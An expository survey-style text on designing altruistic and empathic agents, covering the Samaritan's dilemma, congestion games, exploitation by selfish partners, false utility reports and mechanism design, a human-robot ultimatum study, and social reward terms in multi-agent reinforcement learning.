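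Refusing to help raises the same difficulty as punishing. The economist James Buchanan called it the Samaritan's dilemma. If others know that an agent will help anyone in need, they have less reason to avoid being in need. Alger and Weibull mention two altruists who both save too little for old age because each expects the other to help. Both would be better off if they could commit to not helping.

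According to *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2007), a helper's outcome depends heavily on who moves first. A helper that acts last still gets its best outcome if the other agent cannot change how much of its own payoff the helper must give up to raise that agent's payoff by one unit. An agent that saves nothing changes this amount, because each unit of help is worth more to a poor agent. The helper can then do better by fixing the amount of help in advance. This gives the helper its best outcome if the other agent's choice, at the margin, affects only that agent's own payoff, as the choice of how much to save does.

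Altruism can also make agents harder to govern through rules. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) concerns agents that choose their actions for one another's benefit instead of their own. A designer writes the rules of their interaction and wants every stable outcome to meet some social goal. The paper proves that the designer can achieve fewer goals with such agents than with self-interested ones, and that no rules for them can be both efficient and free of a dictator, for groups of any size. These results apply only to agents that reason entirely in this way, so they don't show what happens at a moderate λ.

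### What to check in a mixed population

Before adding altruistic agents to a road network, a designer should check whether those agents will have the same routes available as everyone else. Hill and Brown (2024) prove in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* that adding altruists never raises the total delay on a series-parallel network if all drivers can use all routes and no combination of connecting roads is closed. In the three-road example, opening road 3 to the altruists would reduce the total from 1.5 to 1.005, slightly below the selfish total. If some combination of roads is closed, altruists can raise the total even when all drivers have the same routes available. In one of Hill and Brown's examples, making half the traffic altruistic raises it from 4 to 5.

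Where these conditions fail, the designer can calculate the effect of the first few altruists. Yi and Wei give a formula for delays that grow linearly with traffic. It adds an altruist's own loss to the change in everyone else's travel time after the others have rerouted. If the sum is positive, a small number of altruists will do harm. Yi and Wei also show that altruists make no difference if all routes take equally long when empty and delays on every road grow with the same power of traffic.

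The outcome also depends on whether the new agents anticipate how others will react. Yi and Wei find that putting the agents under one controller leads to the same equilibrium as separate altruists if the controller takes the human drivers' routes as given and delays do not level off as traffic grows. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) instead models a highway ramp where the controller accounts for how selfish drivers will respond. There, a larger share of controlled vehicles never raises the total delay, but lowers it only when the share passes certain thresholds. On Brown's three roads, a controller with this foresight would keep its vehicles on road 2.

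Finally, a population that mixes selfish and altruistic agents may never settle. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2009) gives an example in which three selfish users and one altruist share two identical servers. The delay per user is 4, 8, 9 or 11 for one to four users on a server. With two users on each server, the total delay is 32. The altruist moves to the other server because a split of three and one lowers the total to 31. A selfish user on the crowded server then moves to cut its own delay from 9 to 8, which restores the even split, and the altruist moves again. Such cycles can't occur when delays rise linearly with the number of users, so a designer should check how delays behave under heavy use, or simulate the system to see whether it settles.

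## Partners that take advantage of an empathic agent

At the bottleneck, a lazy B drives because it expects A to wait. If A is selfish and drives too, they crash. Kampik and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that every agent is empathic. Without that assumption, a selfish partner can benefit from an empathic agent's cooperation without cooperating in return, or misreport its utilities to change what the empathic agent does.

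### A simulation with selfish partners

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, simulated pairs of agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are the same as earlier: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. In each round, the agents choose at the same time and then see the outcome. Most experiments lasted 100 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 to 30 runs with different random seeds.

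Before each round, an agent forecasts whether its partner will cooperate. For a simple forecast, the agent imagines itself in its partner's place and works out which action would benefit it more, given how often the agent itself has cooperated so far. A learned forecast uses a set of hypothetical partners, which differ in how inclined they are to cooperate, how strongly they reciprocate, how consistent they are and how much weight they give to others. After each round, the agent gives more credence to the hypothetical partners that fit what the real one did. If the hypothetical partners would largely act the same way in the next round, the agent relies on the learned forecast. Otherwise, it relies more on the simple one.

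The agent then works out what each action would be worth to itself and to its partner, and combines the two values with weights 1 − λ and λ. In active inference, the framework in the title, agents minimise "expected free energy", which here is mostly the expected payoff with its sign reversed. Agents with the learned forecast also get a bonus for actions likely to reveal their partner's λ. The agent chooses partly at random, but the larger an action's advantage, the more often the agent takes it. An agent's own λ stays fixed during a game.

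When both agents had the same λ, they both cooperated in this share of rounds:

| λ of both agents | With the learned forecast | With the simple forecast only |
|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0.195 | 0.015 |
| **0.4** | 0.530 | 0.285 |
| **0.5** | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| **0.7** | 0.991 | 0.997 |

Cooperation rises most steeply around a weight of 0.4, where cooperating with a cooperator becomes worthwhile. The rise is gradual because the agents choose partly at random. Learning about the partner helps below 0.5 and makes almost no difference above it.

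Selfish agents (λ = 0) rarely cooperated, even with the learned forecast. Selfish pairs both defected in 96% of rounds with the forecast and 100% without it, while pairs with λ = 0.6 and the same forecast both cooperated in 95% of rounds. The result for selfish agents follows partly from the design, because these agents considered only the current round. In a single round, defecting gives a selfish agent a higher payoff whatever its partner does, so a forecast gives it no reason to cooperate.

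The agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner that defected, and earned 4.99 less per round than the partner. In a further test, it cooperated in 97% to 100% of rounds against every fixed strategy it faced. Against a partner that always defected, it earned 0 per round and the partner earned 5.

### Why a better forecast does not help

The exploited agent knew what was coming. Its forecasts of the constant defector had a Brier score of 0.001. This score is the average squared error of a probability forecast, so 0 is perfect. The agent cooperated anyway, and a short calculation shows why. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is better than defecting by

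$$5\lambda - 1 - p.$$

At λ = 0.6 this is 2 − *p*, which is positive for every forecast. A forecast can change the agent's preferred action only if λ is between 0.2 and 0.4.

Even with a weight in that range, the agent responds to its partner in the wrong way to protect itself, cooperating with defectors and defecting on cooperators. This is because cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by only 3.

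The exploited agent is choosing correctly by its own standard. With λ = 0.6, it values an outcome of 0 for itself and 5 for its partner at 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as mutual cooperation. The pair's total is also 5, more than the 2 from mutual defection. The problem is that the partner's owner has a good reason to keep its agent selfish, because a selfish agent earns 5 per round against this one and a cooperative agent earns only 3.

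Albarracin and colleagues report two different results for an agent with λ = 0.2 and the simple forecast, paired with a partner whose λ is 0.7. Both agents cooperated in 49% of rounds in one experiment and in 1.8% in the other. The same formula helps explain the difference. If the agent expects defection, the advantage of cooperating is zero and it is equally likely to cooperate or defect, which fits the first figure. If it expects cooperation, the advantage is −1, which fits the second. The simple forecast therefore seems to have differed between the two experiments, although the paper describes only one version. This means the thresholds in the simulation may not depend on λ alone.

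### Looking further ahead

Looking ahead helps against some partners. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Agents with λ = 0.3 cooperated with a tit-for-tat partner 47% of the time when they considered only the current round. When they also considered the next round, they cooperated 95% of the time, and their own average payoff rose from 2.37 to 2.93. This test was smaller than the others, with 60 rounds and ten runs.

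For an agent with λ = 0.3, defecting on a cooperator is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and cooperating is worth 3, so defecting gains 0.5 in the current round. But tit-for-tat will then defect in the next round, when the agent can get at most 1.5, by cooperating. If it had cooperated in the first round, it could have got 3.5 in the second, so defecting first loses it 2 in that round.

Planning ahead helps an empathic agent only if its partner reacts to what it does. When both agents had λ = 0.4 and one of them planned three rounds ahead instead of a single round, mutual cooperation fell from 53% to 46%, because the partner's next move hardly depended on what the planner did. Planning also can't protect an agent from a partner that always defects, because nothing the agent does will change that partner's behavior.

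### Concern that depends on conduct

The obvious remedy is to lower λ when a partner takes advantage of the agent. Albarracin and colleagues suggest making an agent's λ depend on its estimate of the partner's λ, but they have not built such an agent. In this game, the agent would need a λ above 0.4 for cooperators and below 0.2 for defectors. Economists have proposed several ways to make an agent's concern for a partner conditional on the partner, but only some of these can produce a drop that large.

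Matthew Rabin's model from 1993 makes concern depend on intentions. It scores a partner's kindness by comparing what the partner gives with the midpoint of what it could have given. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating scores +1/2 and defecting −1/2. A player then maximises

$$\text{own payoff} + \text{partner's kindness} \times (1 + \text{own kindness}).$$

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + ½ × 1½ = 3.75 to the player and defecting is worth 5 + ½ × ½ = 5.25, so the player defects. Kindness scores do not grow with the stakes, so mutual cooperation would be stable if every payoff were a quarter as large or less. Mutual defection is stable at any stakes, so these agents resist exploitation but may never start cooperating. A designer would also have to decide how much a unit of kindness is worth in payoffs.

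In David Levine's model from 1998, concern depends on what kind of agent the partner seems to be. A adds B's payoff to its own with a weight of

$$w = \frac{a_A + r\,a_B}{1 + r},$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$, between −1 and 1, describe how altruistic or spiteful each agent is, and *r*, between 0 and 1, is how much A cares about B's character. A has to infer $a_B$ from B's actions.

This gives A too little protection here. A λ of 0.4 corresponds to a *w* of 2/3, so A needs an $a_A$ of at least 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator like itself. If B is selfish, with $a_B = 0$, the formula can at most halve A's weight, to 1/3. But a weight of 1/4 is enough to make A cooperate with a defector, so A would stop only if it concluded that B was spiteful. Levine designed the model to explain how people behave in experiments, so this isn't a flaw in it, but an engineer would need a weight that falls more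 steeply when B is selfish.

Tit-for-tat responds directly to what its partner does, so it does not need to estimate the partner's character. A partner that always defects can exploit it only once. However, it handles errors badly. Suppose two tit-for-tat agents are cooperating and A defects by accident. B defects in the next round while A returns to cooperating, and they continue to alternate, averaging 2.5 each per round. Another accident can turn this into mutual defection. If random errors occur occasionally, the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes in the long run and averages 2.25, however rare the errors are. Misreading a cooperative move as a defection does the same damage as an actual defection.

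Agents with a high fixed λ don't have this problem. In the simulation, pairs with λ = 0.7 returned to cooperation soon after an isolated defection, because their cooperation barely depends on what the partner does. For the same reason, a selfish partner can exploit them.

A compromise is to forgive some defections. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a generous tit-for-tat that, with these payoffs, forgives one defection in three and cooperates anyway. This ends most feuds within a few rounds. Against such an agent, a constant defector averages 2.33 per round and the agent averages 0.67. The agent still does worse than the defector, but the defector would have averaged about 3 by cooperating, so it is worse off for exploiting the agent.

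Forgiveness works better for accidental defections than for honest disagreements about fairness. Stastny and colleagues' agents that maximised the sum of utilities probably punished fair-minded partners because they mistook a different idea of fairness for defection. Such a partner will seem to defect repeatedly, and an agent that lowers its concern each time will end up treating a well-meaning partner as selfish.

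An agent also needs to know how its partner has behaved before it can make its concern conditional on that behavior. Kampik and colleagues' agents meet only once, so they know nothing about a partner's earlier conduct unless others tell them. Albarracin and colleagues propose letting third parties see an agent's past play. They expect this to lower the λ needed for cooperation, but have not tested it.

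### False reports

In the advertising prototype, the agents tell each other their utilities, and nothing checks whether these are true. Suppose the concert-goers do the same, A is banned from the Stravinsky venue, and both use the lazy procedure. Honest reports lead to Bach under the sum and to Mozart under the product, and in each case the agent that loses out can reverse the result with one false number:

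| | Bach together | Mozart together | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum, honest reports** | 6 + 1.1 = 7.1 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Bach |
| **Sum, B reports 0.9 for Bach** | 6 + 0.9 = 6.9 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Mozart |
| **Product, honest reports** | 6 × 1.1 = 6.6 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Mozart |
| **Product, A reports 12 for Bach** | 12 × 1.1 = 13.2 | 3 × 4 = 12 | Bach |

B's lie raises its true utility from 1.1 to 4, and A's lie raises A's from 3 to 6. B's lie is tiny, which would make it hard to detect. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same factor doesn't change which outcome has the highest product, so A has to exaggerate only its utility for Bach.

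The provider's agent can also exploit the advertising prototype by falsely reporting negative utilities, because the prototype multiplies utilities and two negatives give a positive product. Suppose it reports −3 for the vodka advertisement and −4 for the university one, instead of the true 3 and 1. The two sides still prefer different advertisements, so both agents look for the highest product. The vodka advertisement now scores (−3) × (−100) = 300, and the university one scores (−4) × 10 = −40. The user's agent therefore also selects the vodka advertisement, which is worth −100 to the user. Requiring the user's agent to refuse any advertisement that is worse for the user than no advertisement would prevent this.

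If agents agree on the formula for shared utility and truly want to maximize it, they have no reason to lie about their own utilities. But if A adds the two agents' utilities and B multiplies them, B may underreport its utility for Bach without any selfish motive, because it considers Mozart fairer.

### What a designer can do about lying

No choice of formula removes the problem. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 studied rules that pick an outcome without chance or payments, where at least three outcomes can win. They proved that if agents may have any preferences, every such rule either always gives the same agent its favourite outcome or sometimes lets an agent gain by misreporting. Gibbard's proof covers any kind of message, so the result still holds if agents report numbers instead of rankings.

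With only two outcomes, a rule can remove any reason to lie, but it has to ignore how strongly the agents prefer one outcome to the other. B prefers Mozart to Bach whether Bach is worth 1.1 or 0.9 to it. If the rule chose differently in the two cases, B would always send the number that led to Mozart. The rule "go to Mozart unless both prefer Bach" avoids this problem, but unlike the sum and the product, it doesn't take strength of preference into account.

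The theorem guarantees that an agent can gain by lying in at least one situation, but such situations may be rare, and the agent may not recognise them. To lie safely, B needs to know roughly what A will report. In the advertising prototype, the user's agent has this advantage because it sees the provider's utilities before sending its own. Requiring both agents to commit to their numbers before seeing the other's would at least remove this advantage.

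Payments offer another way out. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed a scheme between 1961 and 1973 that chooses the outcome with the highest reported sum and charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. It assumes that money is worth the same to everyone and simply adds to or subtracts from utility. In the concert game with the ban, it works like this:

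| | Chosen | A pays | B pays | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B reports 1.1 for Bach** | Bach | 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 | 0 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| **B reports 0.9 for Bach** | Mozart | 0 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 | 1 |

If B were not there, A would get 6, its best outcome. By lying, B changes the choice to Mozart, which gives A only 3. B then has to pay the difference of 3 and ends up with 1, instead of the 1.1 it would get by being honest. Each agent does best by reporting honestly, whatever the other reports.

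But the payments that keep the agents honest leave them worse off in total here. The scheme picks Bach, which has a total of 7.1 instead of Mozart's 7, and A pays 2.9, so the agents end up with 4.2 between them. If they had gone to Mozart without any payments, they would have had 7. A's payment can't go to B as compensation, because B could then raise it by exaggerating how much it likes Mozart. If B reported a value of 4.05 for Mozart, the scheme would still pick Bach, but A would owe 2.95.

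The scheme also doesn't work for a designer who prefers to maximise the product of utilities. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, with three or more outcomes and unrestricted preferences, payments can make honest reporting optimal only for rules that maximise a weighted sum of utilities, possibly with fixed bonuses for some outcomes. An agent could estimate utilities from behaviour instead of relying on reports, but a partner that knows it is being watched can also act misleadingly.

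### A trial with people

People can exploit an empathic agent too, perhaps more readily than they would exploit each other. In *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*, Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) found that people offered less to a machine than to another person when dividing money. An agent that makes concessions to people may therefore get little back.

*Explaining Sympathetic Actions*, by Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, reports a pilot study on whether a robot gets a better response if it explains its favours. The full account is in a workshop volume edited by Calvaresi, Najjar and colleagues (2019), *Explainable, Transparent Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. A favour here is an action that gives the agent less than it could have had and gives the other party more than the agent's selfish choice would. An agent might do favours because its designer built it to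 be altruistic, to encourage favours in return, or to reach a compromise when a game has no equilibrium. The pilot studied favours meant to encourage favours in return.

People tend to suspect a hidden catch when an unusually generous offer comes without a reason, so explaining a favour can help. But if the agent admits that it hopes for something in return, the favour may look selfish. Kampik and colleagues also ask whether an agent deceives people when its favours look generous but serve its own long-term interest.

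The participants played six rounds of the ultimatum game with a robot that had an animated face. In each round, one player proposed how to divide 100 virtual coins, and the other accepted or rejected the offer. A rejection left both with nothing. The robot and the participant took turns proposing. People often reject low offers in this game as unfair, although a purely selfish player would accept any offer above zero.

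The robot accepted any offer above zero. It opened by proposing 90 coins for itself and 10 for the participant. After that it usually offered the participant as many coins as the participant had last offered it, much like tit-for-tat. If the participant had rejected the robot's last proposal and then offered the robot no more than the robot had proposed to give, the robot raised its offer by 15 coins. It explained its proposals to some participants, for example by saying it was being nice or returning a favour.

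Of 21 people who took part, Kampik and colleagues excluded two who already knew the game. The remaining 19 gave these averages:

| | Not explained (9 people) | Explained (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rejected proposals per game** | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| **Coins for the participant** | 271 | 259 |
| **Coins for the robot** | 174 | 191 |
| **How nice the robot seemed, from 0 to 5** | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| **Games in which neither side got over 1.5 times the other's coins** | 4 of 9 | 7 of 10 |

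Every difference is in the direction Kampik and colleagues expected, but none of those they tested is statistically significant (p-values range from 0.18 to 0.62). One participant took eleven times as many coins as the robot, and in a sample this small, one person can shift the averages noticeably.

The study has other weaknesses. Eighteen of the 19 participants had a technical or scientific background, the only reward was sweets, and the robot often had trouble understanding speech. The niceness rating is especially hard to interpret because the robot told one group that it was nice before the researchers asked how nice it had seemed. Its first "favour" was also an offer to keep 90% of the coins. Kampik and colleagues recommend repeating the study online with a simple chatbot and a more varied group.

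A repeat of the pilot would also need a robot that does no favours. The pilot compared only explained favours with unexplained ones, so it could not show whether doing favours is worthwhile. Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues used a design closer to this in *Reciprocity in Human-Robot Interaction*. Their participants played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a small ultimatum game with both robot and human partners, who followed either tit-for-tat or a random strategy. This design can separate people's response to how a partner behaves from their response to its being a machine.

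## Agents that learn to count other agents' rewards

Kampik and colleagues' agents decide once, and each knows every agent's utility function. A delivery robot, by contrast, acts thousands of times, learns the consequences of its actions as it goes, and can see what other agents do but not how much utility they get from the result. Researchers have mostly studied such agents with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience instead of calculating its choice from a payoff table.

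### Learning from rewards in a group

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects over an episode. The agent starts by acting almost at random. As it learns, it also learns a value function, which estimates how much reward it can still collect from a given situation. After each action, the learning algorithm compares the outcome with this estimate and makes the action more likely if the outcome was better.

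When several agents learn at once, each adapts to others whose policies keep changing. The naive, lazy and full procedures can't be used here, because nobody can list the joint actions of five agents over 1,000 steps. A designer can still make such an agent empathic by changing what it learns to pursue.

Researchers usually test these agents on three games. In Escape Room, each of five agents chooses at every step to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent loses 1 when it pulls the lever. If at least three agents pull in the same step, the door opens and everyone standing at it gets 10. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents pulling and two at the door. The other two games are Clean Up and Commons Harvest, which Willis and colleagues also used. Agents in both get 1 for each apple they collect. In Clean Up, they get nothing for cleaning the river. In Commons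 Harvest, they can also fire a beam that takes 1 from the shooter and 50 from the target. Learners that pursue only their own reward never open the door, rarely clean the river, and strip the apple patches in Commons Harvest bare.

### Adding a social term to the reward

The usual remedy is a social preference, a term in the agent's objective that depends on how the others fare. Agent $i$ then learns to maximise $r_i + F_i$, its own reward plus the social term. Let $x_i$ measure how well agent $i$ is doing, for instance by a running total of its rewards in which older ones gradually fade, and let $\bar{x}$ be the average of this measure over the $N-1$ other agents. Three terms are common:

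- **Others' average:** $F_i = \alpha\,\bar{x}$. The agent gains whenever the others do better on average.
- **Social value orientation:** $F_i = \alpha\,(\cos\phi\; x_i + \sin\phi\;\bar{x})$. Here $\phi$ is the angle that psychologists use to express this measure, so at 45 degrees the term counts the agent's own outcome and the others' equally.
- **Inequity aversion:** the agent loses $\alpha$ for each unit by which another agent is ahead of it and $\beta$ for each unit by which it is ahead of another, averaged over the others:

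$$F_i = -\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_j-x_i,\,0)\;-\;\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(x_i-x_j,\,0).$$

In Escape Room, suppose two agents are at the lever, two are at the door, and the fifth is deciding whether to pull the lever. If it pulls, it loses 1 and the two at the door get 10 each, which raises the average reward of the other four by 5. With the first term, pulling is worthwhile once α exceeds 0.2.

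Inequity aversion behaves differently because it depends on the gaps between agents' rewards instead of their levels, so an agent that dislikes gaps can close them by making everyone worse off. In the concert game without the ban, if A minds only being ahead, it ranks Bach together first while β is below about 0.53, Stravinsky together up to 0.67, and Mozart together above that. Once β passes 1.02, A would rather spend the evening apart, with 1 each, than go to Bach together, where A gets 6 and the other agent gets 1.1.

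As *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* recounts, Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer showed in 2018 that learners which add others' rewards to their own find the cooperative equilibrium more often in stag hunts, games where cooperating gives the highest reward but is risky because the other player may not cooperate. In the same year, Edward Hughes and colleagues applied inequity aversion, a model from economics, to the games Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Agents kept cleaning because they disliked getting more than others, and disliking getting less gave them a reason to punish those who took too much. Kevin McKee and colleagues added social value orientation in 2020. In all three studies, the agents read each other's rewards directly.

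### Leaving others able to earn

A robot that finishes its own job can still leave a mess for whoever comes next. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, proposed rewarding an agent for the prospects it leaves behind. Their agent need not know how many others there are or what they can do. It has a list of value functions $V$ that others might have, with a probability $P(V)$ for each. At every step it receives $\alpha_1 r_1$, its own reward times a "caring coefficient" for itself. When it finishes, in some final state $s'$, it also receives

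$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s'),$$

which is the return that others can expect from that state, times a caring coefficient for them. The factor $\gamma$ discounts later rewards.

In the test world, agents make boxes in a factory that has only one key. If $\alpha_2$ is 0, the first agent leaves with the key and the next agent cannot work. As $\alpha_2$ rises, the first agent begins to return the key, and at higher values it also brings extra wood and a hammer to the factory for the next agent.

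In a second version both agents work at the same time, and the caring agent adds $\alpha_2$ times the other's reward at each step. The other follows a fixed policy. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the returns are:

| Weight on the other ($\alpha_2$) | What the caring agent does | Its return | The other's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.011** | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| **0.011 to 1** | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
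| **Above 1** | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Giving back the key lowers the caring agent's return by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so the caring agent will do it if it gives the other's return any weight above 1/90. Going second lowers its own return by 8 and raises the other's by 8, which requires a weight of 1. In this example, a weight just above 1/90 achieves almost all the benefit, and a weight above 1 only shifts a loss of 8 from one agent to the other.

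An agent's concern for one party can also harm a third. In another example, an agent on its way to an exit can cut through someone's garden, which lowers the owner's reward by 20. If the agent gives the owner's reward no weight, it cuts through, and with a weight of 1 it walks around. With a weight of 10 it builds a fence, which lowers its own reward by 50 and forces a later agent to take the long way too.

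Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they do not say where the list of value functions would come from, and that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. If others can expect only losses, the agent also has an incentive never to finish, because that puts off its share of those losses. They prove that this cannot happen if the agent doesn't discount the future, loses something at every step, and has some way of finishing. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, a follow-up by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), presented the same idea as a way to make an agent respect people with differing values.

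### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues combined maximising the other agents' average reward, which ignores how rewards are divided among them, with inequity aversion, which ignores how much there is to share. They used the constant-elasticity formula, whose weights set the altruism and whose exponent sets the aversion to inequality. Their paper appeared online in July 2026 but is formatted for a 2022 conference, so the methods it compares against are older than the date suggests.

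Wei and colleagues also apply the formula to returns from the current step onwards, so an action gets credit for apples that grow later. The inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues instead compare rewards already received.

They trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Clean Up where the cleaning tool fails half the time. The new agents gave their own return a weight of 0.3 and the partner's 0.7, with an exponent of 0.2. Over ten runs per method:

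| | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Joint reward per step | Evenness of the cleaning (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruism and fairness** | 9 of 10 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| **Inequity aversion** | 2 of 10 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| **Both receive the average reward** | 0 of 10 | 0.18 | 0 |
| **Selfish** | 0 of 10 | 0.12 | 0 |

In the standard version, both of the new agents cleaned in six of ten runs, compared with three for inequity-averse agents. In the harvesting game, the new agents collected 0.72 per step, selfish agents 0.49 and inequity-averse agents 0.43. The harvesting comparison used only one random seed, the same for every method.

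Varying one setting at a time separated the effects of the motives. Putting more weight on the partner increased the amount of cleaning, but at the extreme one agent did most of it. Lowering the exponent spread the cleaning more evenly without changing the amount. The new agents differ from the inequity-averse ones in both their motives and their forward view, so the experiment cannot show how much of the advantage comes from each. The new agents still have to know each other's rewards. They also rarely punish free riders, which Wei and colleagues consider a weakness.

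### Judging others by one's own rewards

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, from October 2026, removes that requirement. Each agent learns a model of its own reward: given what it observed, what it did and what it observed next, how much did it get? It then feeds the model another agent's experience. If $f_i$ is agent $i$'s model, its estimate of agent $j$'s reward is

$$\hat{r}_{ij} = f_i(o_j,\, a_j,\, o_j'),$$

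where $o_j$, $a_j$ and $o_j'$ are $j$'s observation, action and next observation. An agent that has eaten apples knows what an apple is worth to itself, and assigns the same worth when it sees somebody else eat one. If all agents have the same reward function, this estimates $j$'s actual reward.

An agent that only cleans would soon forget what apples are worth, so each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded experiences and keeps learning from them. The social term stays off for the first 20,000 steps, during the model's early training.

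Agent $i$ can use the estimates in its reward or in its policy update. In the first case, it computes the social term from the estimates and adds it to the reward it receives, as earlier methods did with true rewards. In the second, its reward is unchanged. The algorithm uses agent $i$'s own reward model and value function to compute how much better things went than expected for each other agent. It then combines these scores with agent $i$'s own score to decide how much more likely to make agent $i$'s last action.

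The reward version has an optional look-ahead. An agent that has just cleaned the river seems badly off if judged by its past rewards, even though apples are about to grow. The look-ahead corrects for this by adding the value that agent $i$ would place on being in agent $j$'s position.

The design guards against lucky runs. For every method and game, the researchers tried many settings on three random seeds (two when they retuned the agents for a limited view) and chose the one with the highest mean minus its standard deviation. They then trained it from scratch on eight new seeds. The table gives the group's total return and, after the slash, the poorest agent's, for settings chosen by total return:

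| | Escape Room, 5 agents | Clean Up, 5 agents | Commons Harvest, 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No social term** | −0.3 / −0.3 | 248 / 5 | 211 / 28 |
| **True rewards, others' average** | 17 / −1 | 1,530 / 0 | 657 / 1 |
| **True rewards, inequity aversion** | 17 / −1 | 964 / 96 | −1,935 / −771 |
| **Own estimates in the policy update, others' average** | 15.7 / −1 | 1,286 / 83 | 416 / 9 |
| **Own estimates in the reward with look-ahead, inequity aversion** | 17 / −1 | 1,353 / 252 | 271 / 0 |

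In Clean Up, the agents that see true rewards and care about the others' average gather the most apples in the table, 1,530, but their poorest member gets none. The group splits into eaters and cleaners, and the two poorest agents do 96% of the cleaning. The fairest self-referenced agents gather about 12% fewer apples, but each takes roughly a fifth of them, and the poorest gets 252, close to an equal share of 271. They split the cleaning a little less evenly, with the two poorest doing 51% of it, when an equal share for two agents would be 40%.

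Surprisingly, inequity-averse agents do better with estimates than with true rewards. According to the study, true rewards make an agent that has just eaten seem much better off than one that is cleaning. With a strong penalty on being better off, agents that see true rewards stop eating altogether, so tuning settles on a weak penalty. But the self-referenced agents in the table also had the look-ahead, which roughly doubled their harvest and which the agents with true rewards lacked. Most of the advantage with five agents may therefore come from the look-ahead rather than the estimates. With seven agents, the self-referenced version gathered 1,069 apples even without the look-ahead, compared with 345 with true rewards, and the study doesn't isolate the cause.

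Commons Harvest provides the weakest support for self-reference. Agents that put their estimates of others' rewards into the policy update harvested twice as much as agents with no social term and ate their apples, on average, about four times as late in the episode, but agents given the true rewards harvested even more. In the group whose agents cared about the others' average reward, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples. Inequity-averse agents given the true rewards scored far below zero because they fired at one another. The poorest agent scored highest, at 31, in a control where each agent ignores the others and only rescales its own reward, so an even division in this game doesn't show that agents care about one another.

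Whether the estimate works better in the reward or in the policy update depends on the social term. Inequity aversion works only in the reward, where being ahead lowers the agent's reward. In the policy update, it only shifts weight between scores, and agents trained this way never opened the door in Escape Room. The others' average is safer in the policy update, but each agent's share of that average shrinks as the group grows. In Escape Room, agents using this version came close to the best total in a group of five and earned nothing in a group of twelve.

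### Taking turns at the lever

In every group that opens the door in Escape Room, the same two agents collect 10 each in episode after episode, while the same three lose 1 each. One remedy gives each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns across episodes and makes further gains worth less to an agent that has been ahead. With five inequity-averse agents, this let each agent leave through the door in at least a quarter of the episodes. It raised the poorest agent's return from −1 to about 1.3, but the group's total return fell from 17 to about 13.

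The loss is a case of mismatched actions. All five agents were now willing to pull sometimes, but nothing told them whose turn it was. Each pulled in the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If they choose independently, the chance that exactly three pull is

$$\binom{5}{3}\times 0.35^3\times 0.65^2 \approx 0.18,$$

and the observed share was also 0.18. In tests with a related learner, showing the agents their own standing in the ledger, or replacing their separate ledgers with one accurate shared ledger, recovered almost none of the loss. They knew well enough who had been paying and lacked a convention for who should pay next.

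### Seeing less, and wanting different things

During training in the main experiments, each agent receives everything the others observe and do, but not their rewards. A robotaxi would have less information, since it doesn't get the camera feed from a rival's car.

The study partly tests this by limiting each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window around itself, so it must judge scenes from places it may never have seen. It still receives the other agents' windows during training. Agents that weighed the others' average through the policy update gathered about 1,280 apples in Clean Up, as before, and 1,725 with memory added. Their counterparts with true rewards gathered 2,196 but again left the poorest with nothing.

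In the full-view experiment, the look-ahead caused the fair agents' apple count to fall to zero. It relied on a value function that had never learned to value scenes like those in the experiment, so the agents reacted to gaps that did not exist. Their reward estimates still had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards. Removing the look-ahead raised the count to 111, and adding it to agents with true rewards destroyed their cooperation too.

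In a second test in Clean Up, each apple was worth 2 to two of the agents and 1 to the other three. A self-referenced agent cannot detect this difference because it assumes an apple is worth the same to every agent as it is to itself. Still, for each of the three social terms, the poorest agent did better in the self-referenced group than in the group with true rewards: 101 against 1 for the others' average, 224 against 117 for inequity aversion, and 121 against 16 for social value orientation.

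This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because even the agents that could see the difference in tastes did not act on it. In every group, agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the rest. Ignoring tastes did no harm because no agent was using them and all the agents valued apples.

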